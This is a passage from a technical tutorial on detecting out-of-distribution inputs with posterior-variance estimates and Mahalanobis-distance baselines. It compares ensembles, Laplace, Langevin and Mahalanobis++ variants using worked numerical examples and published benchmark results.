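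| Variational inference | Draws weights from a simple distribution fitted to the posterior | The best fit within that family, usually independent Gaussians |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Simulates a particle sliding over the posterior density | The posterior, given enough time |
| Local Langevin sampling | Takes noisy gradient steps from the trained weights | A version of the posterior held near those weights |

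*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) treats an ensemble of $K$ networks as an approximate posterior with probability $1/K$ at each of $K$ MAP estimates. This approximation covers several separate regions of good parameter settings but ignores the spread within each. It also weights the regions by how often training reaches them, which need not match their posterior probability. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) notes that such ensembles do not provably converge to the posterior, and adds a term that pushes the networks apart so that they converge. When Jordahn and colleagues added local spread around each of up to 20 ensemble members, results on OOD data improved slightly, but predictions on ID data often got worse.

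Dropout can be interpreted as Bayesian variational inference in which the approximating family consists of networks with randomly missing units. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) uses this interpretation and combines dropout with ensembling. In several settings, the combination approximated the posterior more accurately than a plain ensemble. The simple families used in dropout and variational inference also limit where the variance can be large, which needs to be checked separately.

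Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives the closest thing to a reference posterior for a neural network. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used 512 specialised processors to run it for a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each sample took about 70,000 gradient steps over the full training data, and 720 samples took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training. The three runs still had not fully mixed in parameter space, although they agreed well on most predictions. Deep ensembles came closer to these reference predictions than standard variational inference did.

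Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples the posterior more accurately than a deep ensemble, but it improved detection only modestly. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, Izmailov and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.857 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.853 for a deep ensemble on CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in other classes. The figures were 0.881 and 0.853 on photographs of house numbers. They scored inputs by the confidence of the averaged prediction, so these results do not test posterior variance directly. Daxberger and colleagues, also using CIFAR-10 as ID data, report an average AUROC of 0.940 for the ensemble, 0.922 for the default last-layer Laplace approximation and 0.887 for variational inference. Laplace needed almost no more compute than a single network, while the other two needed two to five times as much.

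Local Langevin sampling starts at the trained weights $\hat{w}$ and repeats the step

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\left[n\beta\,\nabla L(w) + \gamma\,(w - \hat{w})\right] + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\eta$$

Here $L$ is the average loss, usually estimated from a small batch of data, $\epsilon$ is the step size and $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The term with $\gamma$ pulls the weights back towards $\hat{w}$ and acts as a Gaussian prior centred there. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives the data their usual weight, but in the theory that Hitchcock and Hoogland use, $\beta$ is proportional to $1/\log n$. With 50,000 examples and a constant of 1, each example gets about a tenth of its usual weight. In directions where the loss is flat, the sampled variance is about $1/\gamma$, so the engineer sets it by choosing $\gamma$, just as choosing $\tau^2$ sets it in the Laplace procedure.

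Existing convergence proofs for Langevin sampling rely on assumptions that fail for networks as simple as $abx$. Hitchcock and Hoogland instead tested five samplers on deep linear networks, where the rate at which the volume shrinks is known exactly. The most accurate sampler adapts the step size to each parameter.

All these methods add sampling error. If the outputs are roughly Gaussian, a variance estimated from five networks has a standard error of about 71% of the true variance. With thirty networks, it is still about 26%. This noise makes the ranking of inputs with similar true variances unreliable. Computing $g^\top C g$ doesn't add this noise.

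### Which number to report

A detector can report the variance of the logit, but there are three common alternatives. Probability variance converts each sampled logit into a probability and takes the variance of those. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is highest when all classes are equally probable. Mutual information is the part of that entropy that comes from disagreement between networks:

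$$\text{predictive entropy} = \text{average entropy of each network's prediction} + \text{mutual information}$$

The average entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) shows that probability variance, averaged over the classes, is, up to a constant factor, the leading term in a series expansion of mutual information. Averaged probability variance and mutual information therefore tend to rise and fall together.

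The table shows how the measures differ for the three-feature classifier if the logits are Gaussian with the Laplace variances. Entropy and mutual information are in nats. The last row is an extreme version of the first kind of image.

| Input | Logit variance | Probability variance | Mutual information | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and clear (1, 0, 0) | 0.87 | 0.000003 | 0.0007 | 0.01 |
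| Familiar and ambiguous (0, 1, 0) | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| New feature (0, 0, 1) | 6.9 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Extreme (3, 0, 0) | 7.9 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Only logit variance flags both the new image and the extreme one. Predictive entropy can't separate the new image from the ambiguous one. Mutual information and probability variance can, but they miss the extreme image because its sampled logits, though they vary widely around 20.7, nearly all convert to a probability of almost exactly 1.

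Li and colleagues measured the problem with ambiguous images on ImageNet-1k. Many of its photographs show objects from several classes, and human annotators had recorded which labels apply to each. These photographs are ID, but networks are more uncertain about them than about other ID images. Scores computed from the logits of single networks separated them from photographs of new classes with an AUROC of only around 0.6. This result counts against predictive entropy and similar measures, but it does not show that mutual information or posterior variance would fail in the same way.

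Direct comparisons of the epistemic measures give conflicting results. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025), with ImageNet as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.935 with a Laplace approximation and 0.876 with dropout. A measure based on the Brier score, which equals the probability variance summed over the classes, had AUROCs of 0.892 and 0.753 respectively. It also did worse than mutual information on ImageNet-O, a harder OOD set. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) found that a variance-based measure did as well as mutual information and sometimes better. An engineer should therefore choose the measure before looking at the OOD results, since picking the best of four measures afterwards inflates the AUROC.

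### Cheaper estimates from 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods keep the form $g^\top C g$ and simplify $C$. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) replaces $C$ with the identity matrix. This leaves $g^\top g$, the squared length of the gradient $g$ of a predicted probability. Computing it requires one forward and one backward pass through the network and no training data.

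They compared the result with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on small synthetic problems. In classification, the rank correlation ranged from 0.44 to 0.99, and using the estimated curvature barely improved it. In nonlinear regression, using the curvature raised the correlation from 0.81 to 0.97. On one problem, the correlation dipped for medium-sized networks and recovered to 0.87 at about a million parameters.

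They also argue that a $C$ computed from the wrong data can be worse than the identity. This matters for large language models, whose training data are usually unavailable. They trained a text classifier on newsgroup posts, then computed the curvature from posts on one topic at a time. Each estimate made the variance too low on its own topic. The ranking from the full data had a correlation of 0.979 with the ranking from the identity, and 0.920 to 0.962 with the rankings from the single-topic estimates.

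For OOD detection, however, using the identity removes most of what the posterior contributes. In the three-feature classifier, the squared gradient of the probability is 0.0625 for both the ambiguous image and the new one, because $g$ does not reflect that ten training images used the second feature and none used the third. Grünefeld and colleagues do not present the gradient norm as an OOD detector, and they avoid OOD tests because they think epistemic uncertainty depends on which parameter settings are plausible, not on distance from the data. Yet *Identity Curvature Laplace Approximation for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) found that replacing the curvature with the identity improved detection on three image benchmarks. With a last-layer posterior, the logit variance then depends only on the length of the feature vector, so the improvement would not come from information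 about where the training data lie.

*General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances* (2025) extends the formula to any quantity computed from a network, such as the sum of its predictions for a week. The covariance still comes from the trained network, but the gradient is now that of the new quantity. Under strong conditions, the error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1.5}$.

Nodet and George (2026), in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, instead ask how much the prediction would change if one collected the training data again. They linearise the network and apply two estimators from classical regression. "Ho" assumes equal noise everywhere, while "HeC3" uses the actual residuals, so it also responds to regions with noisy labels.

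These estimators differ from the Laplace variance in directions without data. Let $h$ be the amount of training data in a direction, measured as the sum of squared gradients, and $\lambda$ the strength of the weight penalty. The Laplace variance is proportional to $1/(h + \lambda)$, which is largest when $h = 0$. The variance from these estimators is proportional to $h/(h + \lambda)^2$, which is zero when $h = 0$. If no training input uses a feature, the penalty sets its weight to zero in every repetition, so the prediction never changes.

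Nodet and George tested the estimators by leaving one kind of image out of the training data. Ho detected the missing kind with an AUROC of 0.80 on handwritten digits and 0.69 on pictures of clothing, and HeC3 did about equally well. They also used the scores to find misclassified CIFAR-10 images. With a standard image network, Ho had an AUROC of 0.85 using all layers and 0.67 using only the last, while an ensemble of ten networks had 0.88. Restricting the calculation to the last layer made the results much worse on this task, unlike in the tests by Daxberger and colleagues.

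*Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (Edeling and Coveney, 2026) keeps only the few directions of greatest curvature. It also uses the average loss instead of the sum, so the variance doesn't shrink as the data grow. On a small regression problem with 50 data points, the method needed two directions for its 90% intervals to cover 90% of held-out ID data, while the usual scaling needed 31 directions.

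This method can give a poor OOD score even when its coverage on ID data is good, because it keeps the directions with the greatest curvature, which the data determine best, and discards the rest. In the three-feature classifier, keeping only the top two directions would remove the third feature and reduce the new image's logit variance from 6.9 to 0.

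## Computing the Mahalanobis baseline

The Mahalanobis score needs one trained classifier and one pass over its training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* as a detector for already trained networks. Unlike leverage, it uses a separate mean for each class, so it can detect inputs in the gap between two clusters.

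### The procedure

1. Run every training input through the network and record its features $\varphi_i$.
2. Average the features of each class $c$ to get the class mean $\mu_c$.
3. Subtract from each feature vector the mean of its own class, and compute a single covariance matrix from all the differences:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\varphi_i - \mu_{y_i})(\varphi_i - \mu_{y_i})^\top$$

4. For a new input with features $\varphi$, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and keep the smallest:

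$$M = \min_c\,(\varphi - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\varphi - \mu_c)$$

5. Set the 95% threshold on held-out ID inputs, as for any other score.

All classes share one covariance matrix because a single class rarely has enough data to estimate its own. ImageNet-1k has at most 1,300 training images per class, and a covariance matrix estimated from 1,300 images has no inverse if the network has 2,048 features. Even the shared matrix can lack an inverse, for instance when a feature is zero for every training image. Adding a small constant to the diagonal makes it invertible.

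The threshold should be computed from held-out inputs. The network has been fitted to its training inputs, so their features tend to lie closer to the class means than those of new in-distribution inputs.

Lee and colleagues justify the score with a Gaussian model. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu_c$ and shared covariance $\Sigma$, the log density of a class at $\varphi$ is a constant minus half the squared distance, so the nearest class has the highest density. Under this model, the probability of each class given the features has the same form as the output of an ordinary classifier's last layer, because the term $\varphi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\varphi$ is the same for every class and cancels, leaving an expression linear in $\varphi$. From this, Lee and colleagues suggest that a trained network's features might be Gaussian too. The shared form does not establish this,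 since many other feature distributions lead to the same kind of classifier. As evidence, they report that assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the network's own output.

### A two-class example

Suppose a network has two features and two classes, with means (0, 0) and (4, 0). The shared variances are 1 for the first feature and 0.25 for the second, with no correlation. For an input with features (1, 0.5), the distances to the two means are

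$$\frac{1^2}{1} + \frac{0.5^2}{0.25} = 2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{3^2}{1} + \frac{0.5^2}{0.25} = 10$$

so the score is 2. An input at (2, 2) is equally far from both means, and its score is 4/1 + 4/0.25 = 20.

If the features are Gaussian, an ID input's squared distance from its own class mean follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, one per feature. This distribution has 95% of its probability below 5.99. With that threshold, the detector accepts (1, 0.5) and rejects (2, 2). It also accepts (2, 0), which lies halfway between the classes and scores 4, because being two standard deviations from the mean in one direction is not unusual for either class.

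With 512 features, the chi-squared threshold would be about 566. Real features deviate too much from the Gaussian model for this number to be reliable, so step 5 sets the threshold using held-out data instead.

### The original results

Lee and colleagues added two refinements. One changes the input before scoring it, by moving each pixel a small step $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the score:

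$$\hat{x} = x - \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x M)$$

This helps when the step lowers the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images. The other refinement computes a score at each of several layers of the network and takes a weighted sum of the scores.

The table gives their results for a 34-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as OOD data. ODIN, the strongest earlier method in their comparison, perturbs the input in a similar way and then uses the predicted probability.

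| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted probability | 0.899 | 67.5% |
| ODIN | 0.967 | 13.5% |
| Mahalanobis score alone | 0.939 | 45.5% |
| with input perturbation | 0.983 | 7.7% |
| with layer weighting | 0.984 | 8.6% |
| with both | 0.991 | 3.6% |

Only the versions with refinements beat ODIN, and tuning them required OOD data. Lee and colleagues chose $\epsilon$ and the layer weights using 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset that they used in the test. They set the weights by training a logistic regression to distinguish the two sets, so the detector they tested on house numbers had already been tuned on images of house numbers.

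They also tuned the refinements without OOD data, using adversarial images, which are ID images altered slightly to make the network fail. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, this lowered the AUROC on house numbers from 0.991 to 0.955. With CIFAR-100, it lowered the AUROC from 0.984 to 0.844 and raised FPR95 from 8% to 58%. A posterior-variance detector that has seen no OOD data should therefore be compared with the unrefined score. Müller and Hein (2025) write in *Mahalanobis++* that the field has since moved to using only the features just before the last layer.

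### Where the signal comes from

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found the shared covariance implausible. A classifier's features tend to spread outwards from the origin in a different direction for each class, so the classes should differ in the shape of their spread. To find out why the score worked anyway, they split it into parts. In terms of the principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the data vary along them, a squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum:

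$$\sum_{j} \frac{d_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

Here $d_j$ is the input's deviation from the mean along component $j$ and $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the training data along it.

Their network had 512 features and was trained on CIFAR-10. A classifier using only the nine components with the most variance kept the full accuracy of 94.1%, while one using only the other 503 reached 20.5%. Yet for detecting house numbers, distance from the overall mean had an AUROC of 0.939 with either those 503 components or all 512. Distance from the nearest class mean also had an AUROC of 0.939.

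The class means were unnecessary in this test, and the signal came from directions that contribute little to classification. Training inputs barely vary in these directions, so dividing by $\lambda_j$ turns a small deviation into a large distance. A last-layer Laplace approximation weights directions in a similar way, but its prior limits how large the weights can get.

House numbers look very different from the CIFAR-10 photographs, and the result reverses when the OOD images are more similar to the ID images. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, used CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data. The two sets' average distances differed in about the first 120 components but were similar in the rest, so the rest mostly added noise to the score. Using only the first 76 components raised the AUROC from 0.750 to 0.797.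 Distance from the overall mean, which had worked for house numbers, had an AUROC of only 0.529.

A simulation by Ren and colleagues shows how much noise the uninformative directions can add. The data have 1,024 independent features, each with standard deviation 0.25. The two classes have means of −1 and 1 in the first feature, and the OOD inputs are centred on −3 and 3. The other features have mean zero for both ID and OOD inputs. An OOD input is about eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean in the first feature, which adds about 64 to its score. The other 1,023 features add about 1,023 to every score, with a standard deviation of about 45. This variation partly obscures the difference of 64, and the AUROC was 0.831, even though the first feature alone separates the groups almost perfectly.

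### The relative Mahalanobis score

To remedy this, Ren and colleagues subtract a second distance, $M_0$. They fit one Gaussian to the whole training set, ignoring the labels, and define $M_0$ as the squared Mahalanobis distance from its mean. The relative score is $M - M_0$. Up to a constant and a factor of −2, it is the log ratio of the nearest class's density to the density of the whole training set.

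In the two-class example, if the classes are equally common, the overall mean is (2, 0). The overall variance of the first feature is 5, of which 1 comes from the spread within each class and 4 from the distance between the class means. The second feature's variance stays at 0.25 because both classes have the same mean on that feature.

| Features | $M$ | $M_0$ | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
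| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| (1, 0.5) | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| (2, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (2, 2) | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| (0, 2) | 16 | 16.8 | −0.8 |

The second feature adds the same amount to $M$ and $M_0$, so the subtraction removes it. The same happens in any direction that is uncorrelated with the rest and in which all classes have the same mean. In the simulation, the subtraction removed the 1,023 uninformative features and raised the AUROC to 1.

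However, the relative score can't detect anything unusual in those directions. The inputs (2, 0) and (2, 2) both score 4, although (2, 2) is four standard deviations from the training data in the second feature. For Gaussian features, the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is about 2.6, so the detector rejects both. But it accepts (0, 2) and (0, 200), which have the same relative score as the centre of the first class. Kamoi and Kobayashi found their signal in directions that matter little for classification, and the relative score discounts many such directions.

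On near OOD inputs, the relative score usually helped. Ren and colleagues report these AUROCs:

| ID and OOD data | Network | $M$ | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | trained from scratch | 0.749 | 0.810 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | trained from scratch | 0.885 | 0.897 |
| Known and new bacteria (DNA) | trained from scratch | 0.531 | 0.690 |
| Known and new user requests (text) | pre-trained only | 0.755 | 0.920 |
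| Known and new user requests (text) | pre-trained, then fine-tuned | 0.979 | 0.976 |
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | pre-trained, then fine-tuned | 0.944 | 0.931 |

Here fine-tuning means further training on the ID classes. Ren and colleagues suspect that it removes most of the uninformative directions, leaving little for the subtraction to correct.

They also found that $M$ can get worse as the network gets better. On the DNA data, its AUROC was 0.662 after 50,000 training steps and 0.531 after 500,000, while the network's test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%. The relative score improved along with the accuracy.

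*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance matrix instead of subtracting a distance. With a small network, this raised the average AUROC on four near-OOD tests from 0.688 to 0.798, but the average FPR95 was still 62%. The adjustment also improved the relative score.

### Why the score varies between networks

Müller and Hein computed the score for 44 publicly available ImageNet classifiers on five OOD datasets. Networks with similar accuracy gave very different results. On NINCO, a set of near OOD photographs, FPR95 was 58.2% for SwinV2-B and 31.3% for a vision transformer (ViT) with slightly lower ImageNet accuracy.

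They traced the difference to the two assumptions of the Gaussian model. One is that the features of each class are Gaussian. The length of a high-dimensional Gaussian vector varies little, because its square is a sum of many terms whose fluctuations mostly cancel. SwinV2-B's feature vectors have 1,024 dimensions, but their lengths vary widely within and between classes, and the features have many more extreme values than a Gaussian would.

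The other assumption is that all classes have the same covariance. Suppose two equally common classes have variances 1 and 9 along some direction, so that the shared variance is 5. If an OOD input is four standard deviations from the first class's mean along this direction, the deviation should add 16 to the distance, but it adds only 16/5 = 3.2. Most of the false alarms come from ID inputs in the wider class. Müller and Hein measured the average squared relative difference between the variances of individual classes and the shared variances, and found 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for the ViT.

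As a result, the detector tends to accept any input with a small feature norm. Müller and Hein tested this by rescaling SwinV2-B's feature vectors for OOD images. The detector accepted all of the images when they halved the vectors' lengths or shrank them to zero, and rejected all of them when they doubled the lengths.

A vector of zeros can count as familiar because the threshold must be high enough to allow for the scatter of the training inputs around their class means. The average squared Mahalanobis distance of these inputs from their own class means always equals the number of features, here 1,024, because each direction contributes 1 on average. The zero vector has no scatter, so its score is only the squared distance from the origin to the nearest class mean, which can easily be below the threshold.

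This explains a failure that earlier work found on supposedly easy inputs. Black or single-coloured images activate few of a network's units and so have small feature norms. SwinV2 failed 10 of 17 tests with synthetic images of this kind, where a test counts as failed if FPR95 is at least 10%.

### Normalising the features

Müller and Hein's fix, Mahalanobis++, divides each feature vector by its length before estimating the means and covariance, and does the same to the feature vector of each new input. This cut mean FPR95 over the 44 networks from 42.5% to 34.9%, and SwinV2, which had failed 10 noise tests, failed none. The class variances of SwinV2-B also became more alike, with the deviation falling from 0.26 to 0.12. The false alarms at the 95% threshold came from 728 of the 1,000 classes, up from 634.

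The table shows FPR95 in percent, averaged over the five OOD datasets. "Augreg" is a training recipe that combines data augmentation with regularisation, and "contrastive" means training that pulls images of the same class together in feature space.

| Network | $M$ | $M$, normalised | Relative | Relative, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 41.6 | 26.7 | 36.9 | 30.6 |
| ViT-B, augreg | 25.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.5 |
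| ViT-L, augreg | 21.0 | 23.9 | 25.2 | 25.8 |
| ResNet50 | 49.5 | 52.0 | 62.5 | 70.4 |
| ResNet50, contrastive | 95.5 | 44.5 | 90.2 | 63.7 |
| Mean of 44 networks | 42.5 | 34.9 | 41.8 | 38.9 |

Normalisation improved $M$ for every network except the two augreg ViTs and the standard ResNet50. The feature norms of these ViTs already vary little, so normalisation had little to correct. How much the norms vary depends more on the training recipe than on the architecture. Another ViT-B started from the same pre-trained weights but was fine-tuned differently, and normalisation reduced its FPR95 from 54.2% to 38.2%. ResNet50 did not improve on average because normalisation reduced its FPR95 from 75.5% to 65.4% on near OOD data but raised it from 32.2% to 43.0% on far OOD data.

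Normalisation also discards the length of the feature vector, so two inputs whose features point in the same direction get the same score. The loss is usually worth accepting, because feature norm is an inconsistent signal of whether an input is OOD. Müller and Hein found that natural OOD photographs often have larger norms than ID photographs, while synthetic noise tends to have smaller ones.

### Adjustable normalisation

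Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, treat normalisation as a matter of degree. They replace each feature vector $\varphi$ with

$$\frac{\varphi}{\lVert\varphi\rVert^{\beta}}$$

which keeps its direction and changes its length to $\lVert\varphi\rVert^{1-\beta}$. Setting $\beta = 0$ leaves the features alone and $\beta = 1$ gives Mahalanobis++. For feature vectors of length 4 and 16, $\beta = 0.5$ gives lengths of 2 and 4, while $\beta = -0.5$ exaggerates the difference to 8 and 64.

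To explain why networks differ, they write the squared Mahalanobis distance as the squared Euclidean distance times a stretch factor. The stretch factor is the average of $1/\lambda_j$, weighted by the share of the squared deviation that lies along component $j$. In the two-class example, (2, 2) has a squared Euclidean distance of 8 from either mean, half of it along each axis. The stretch factor is 0.5/1 + 0.5/0.25 = 2.5, so the squared Mahalanobis distance is 8 × 2.5 = 20. For (2, 0), the squared Mahalanobis distance is 4 × 1 = 4. Scores of ID inputs can therefore vary because the inputs lie at different distances from their class means or because they deviate in directions with different variances.

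Across networks, two properties of the ID features predicted how well the detectors performed. One is the local intrinsic dimension $m$, the number of directions in which the data spread around an input, estimated from the distances to its 50 nearest neighbours. The other is the steepness $|s|$ with which the within-class variances fall from one component to the next, on a log scale. Networks with a lower $m|s|$ tended to have a lower FPR95.

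Janiak and colleagues use the same product to choose $\beta$ without OOD data. They compute it for values of $\beta$ between −2 and 2, average the results at the two ends, and pick the value in between whose product is furthest from that average. For most networks this picks a maximum of $m|s|$, although in comparisons between networks lower was better. They acknowledge that the pattern across networks need not hold within one. The rule is therefore best judged by its results, here as mean FPR95 over the same five OOD datasets:

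| Networks | $\beta = 0$ | $\beta = 1$ | Chosen $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 transformers fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k | 37.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% |
| All 21 networks in the full results | 40.4% | 37.6% | 37.2% |

The chosen $\beta$ improves on plain normalisation by less than one percentage point on average. The gain is larger for the two augreg ViTs. In these tests, $\beta = 1$ raised FPR95 from 35.7% to 38.7% for the base model and from 25.3% to 28.2% for the large one, while the chosen $\beta$ gave 35.8% and 25.3%. But the rule can also give a poor $\beta$. For the large network EVA02-L, FPR95 was 37.0% with $\beta = 0$, 37.8% with $\beta = 1$ and 40.2% with the chosen $\beta$.

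### Which variant to run

The best default baseline is Mahalanobis++, which scores an input by its smallest Mahalanobis distance to a class mean. It uses normalised features from just before the last layer, with no input perturbation or layer weighting. It had the lowest average FPR95 in the largest comparison and has nothing to tune. Reporting the score without normalisation as well takes almost no extra work and allows comparison with older papers.

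Three cases call for a different choice:

- **The feature norms of ID inputs vary little.** Use the features without normalisation, as for the augreg ViTs. An engineer can check this by plotting the norms for each class, which requires no OOD data.
- **The network has had no fine-tuning on the ID classes.** Try the relative score. For an EVA02 network fine-tuned on a larger set of ImageNet classes but not on ImageNet-1k itself, Janiak and colleagues report an FPR95 of 56.5% for $M$, 50.6% with normalisation and 36.7% for the relative score. DINOv2, which learned its features without labels, is a counterexample, at 33.8%, 34.5% and 41.4%.
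- **The expected OOD inputs are near OOD.** Add the relative score with normalised features. On NINCO, it had a mean FPR95 of 42.1% over Janiak and colleagues' 21 networks, against 45.0% for Mahalanobis++. Over Müller and Hein's 44 networks, the two were nearly equal, at 43.2% and 42.9%.

No single variant is best for ResNet50, since normalisation helps with near OOD inputs and hurts with far ones. In every case, the engineer should choose both the baseline and the measure of posterior variance before looking at the OOD results. No variant can separate ID from OOD inputs if the network gives them the same features.

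## Checking what happens far from the data

If networks that fit the training data disagree about unfamiliar inputs, they should disagree most about inputs very far from that data. This case is easy to check because networks behave simply enough there that we can calculate their limits. The result depends on how we measure disagreement. As an input moves away from the data, the variance of the logit usually grows without limit, while the variance of the probability levels off, sometimes close to zero.

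### Why a single network becomes certain

A ReLU network consists of linear layers and units that output the larger of zero and their input. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough factor makes a ReLU classifier almost certain of one class.

The proof rests on the shape of the function. Wherever the same units are switched on, the network is linear apart from a constant. The input space splits into finitely many such regions, and each is convex, so a straight line that leaves a region never returns to it. Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing factor $\delta$ moves it along a straight line, which must therefore end in one last region. From there on, the logit of class $k$ is

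$$f_k(\delta x) = \delta\, v_k^\top x + a_k$$

with $v_k$ and $a_k$ fixed. The class with the largest slope $v_k^\top x$ pulls away from the others, and its probability tends to 1. With three classes, slopes of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, and constants of zero, the highest probability is 0.41 at $\delta = 1$, 0.88 at $\delta = 10$ and 0.99995 at $\delta = 50$. The theorem requires that no two classes share the same $v_k$ in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition.

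Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, only increases the factor by which an input must be scaled up to reach high confidence. Hein and colleagues measured this factor by scaling up random noise images until the confidence (the highest class probability) reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers. Training the networks to give low confidence on noise raised the median to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 but left it at 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

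### What a Gaussian posterior changes

Kristiadi and colleagues proved that a Gaussian posterior over the weights of a two-class ReLU network keeps the network's confidence below a limit, however far the input is from the data. A posterior over the last layer alone is enough.

In the last region, the features are $\delta u$ plus a constant, where the vector $u$ holds each feature's rate of growth. If the last-layer weights have mean $\hat{w}$ and covariance $C$, the logit's mean is about $\delta\,\hat{w}^\top u$ and its standard deviation is about $\delta\sqrt{u^\top C u}$. Both grow linearly with $\delta$, so their ratio approaches a constant.

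To convert the ratio into a confidence, Kristiadi and colleagues use an approximation that MacKay also used. For a logit with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the average probability is about

$$\sigma\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}}\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

As $\delta$ grows, the 1 under the root becomes negligible and $\delta$ cancels. Taking the worst case over all directions $u$ gives the bound

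$$\text{limiting confidence} \;\le\; \sigma\left(\frac{\lVert\hat{w}\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}/8}}\right)$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest variance that the posterior gives to any direction of the weights.

A one-dimensional example shows how weak this bound can be. Let the logit be $wx$, where $w$ has mean 2 and variance 0.5. The formula gives a limit of $\sigma(4.51) = 0.989$. When $x$ is large and positive, every network with a positive $w$ gives class 1 a probability of almost 1, and every network with a negative $w$ gives it almost 0. The exact average therefore approaches the probability that $w$ is positive, which is 0.998. This exceeds 0.989 because the theorem bounds MacKay's approximation, not the exact average. With a weight variance of 8, both calculations give a limit of about 0.76.

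The guarantee is therefore weak when the posterior is narrow. For the three-feature classifier in the section on the Laplace approximation, the weight vector has length 6.9 and the smallest variance is 0.38, so the bound is about $1 - 2\times 10^{-8}$. This is below 1, as the theorem states, but too close to 1 to be useful for detection.

A wider prior lowers the limit, and Kristiadi and colleagues prove that confidence falls as the prior variance rises. Confidence also falls on ID inputs, so they chose the prior variance to keep confidence high on ID images and low on noise images. Their tests far from the data also used noise images, scaled up by 100 or 2,000, which favours the method. Even so, a last-layer Laplace approximation had 99.9% confidence on the scaled noise when trained on ten classes of digits, though only 17% when trained on CIFAR-10. The theorem covers only two-class problems,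 so neither result directly confirms or contradicts it.

### Logit variance and probability variance

The next table follows the one-dimensional classifier outwards.

| Variance of $w$ | Input $x$ | Logit variance | Confidence | Probability variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.862 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 50 | 0.997 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 5,000 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 0.726 | 0.10 |
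| 8 | 10 | 800 | 0.760 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 100 | 80,000 | 0.760 | 0.18 |

Suppose the ID inputs lie around $x = 1$. Logit variance flags the distant inputs in both cases, but probability variance flags them only in the second. In the first, probability variance falls from 0.007 to 0.002, so it ranks the distant inputs as more familiar than the ID ones. Confidence does this in both cases.

The limits of 0.002 and 0.18 follow from the share of networks that predict each class. If a share $q$ of the networks gives class 1 a probability of 1 and the rest give it 0, the variance is $q(1-q)$. Mutual information also levels off, at 0.017 nats in the first case and 0.55 nats in the second.

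Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, call the underlying effect boundary suppression. A probability with mean $\mu$ can't have a variance above $\mu(1-\mu)$, so the variance must vanish as $\mu$ approaches 0 or 1, however much the logits differ. To correct for this, they divide each class's variance by $2\mu$ and add up the results. In the first case of the example, this raises the score from 0.03 at $x = 1$ to a limit of 0.5, which would flag the distant inputs. However, the score is meant to approximate mutual information, and 0.5 is far above the actual value of 0.017. Their skewness check would mark the approximation as unreliable here.

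Sampling can also hide disagreement within the posterior. With $q = 0.998$, thirty networks drawn from the posterior all choose the same class about 93% of the time. The estimated probability variance is then almost exactly zero, and no rescaling can recover the disagreement.

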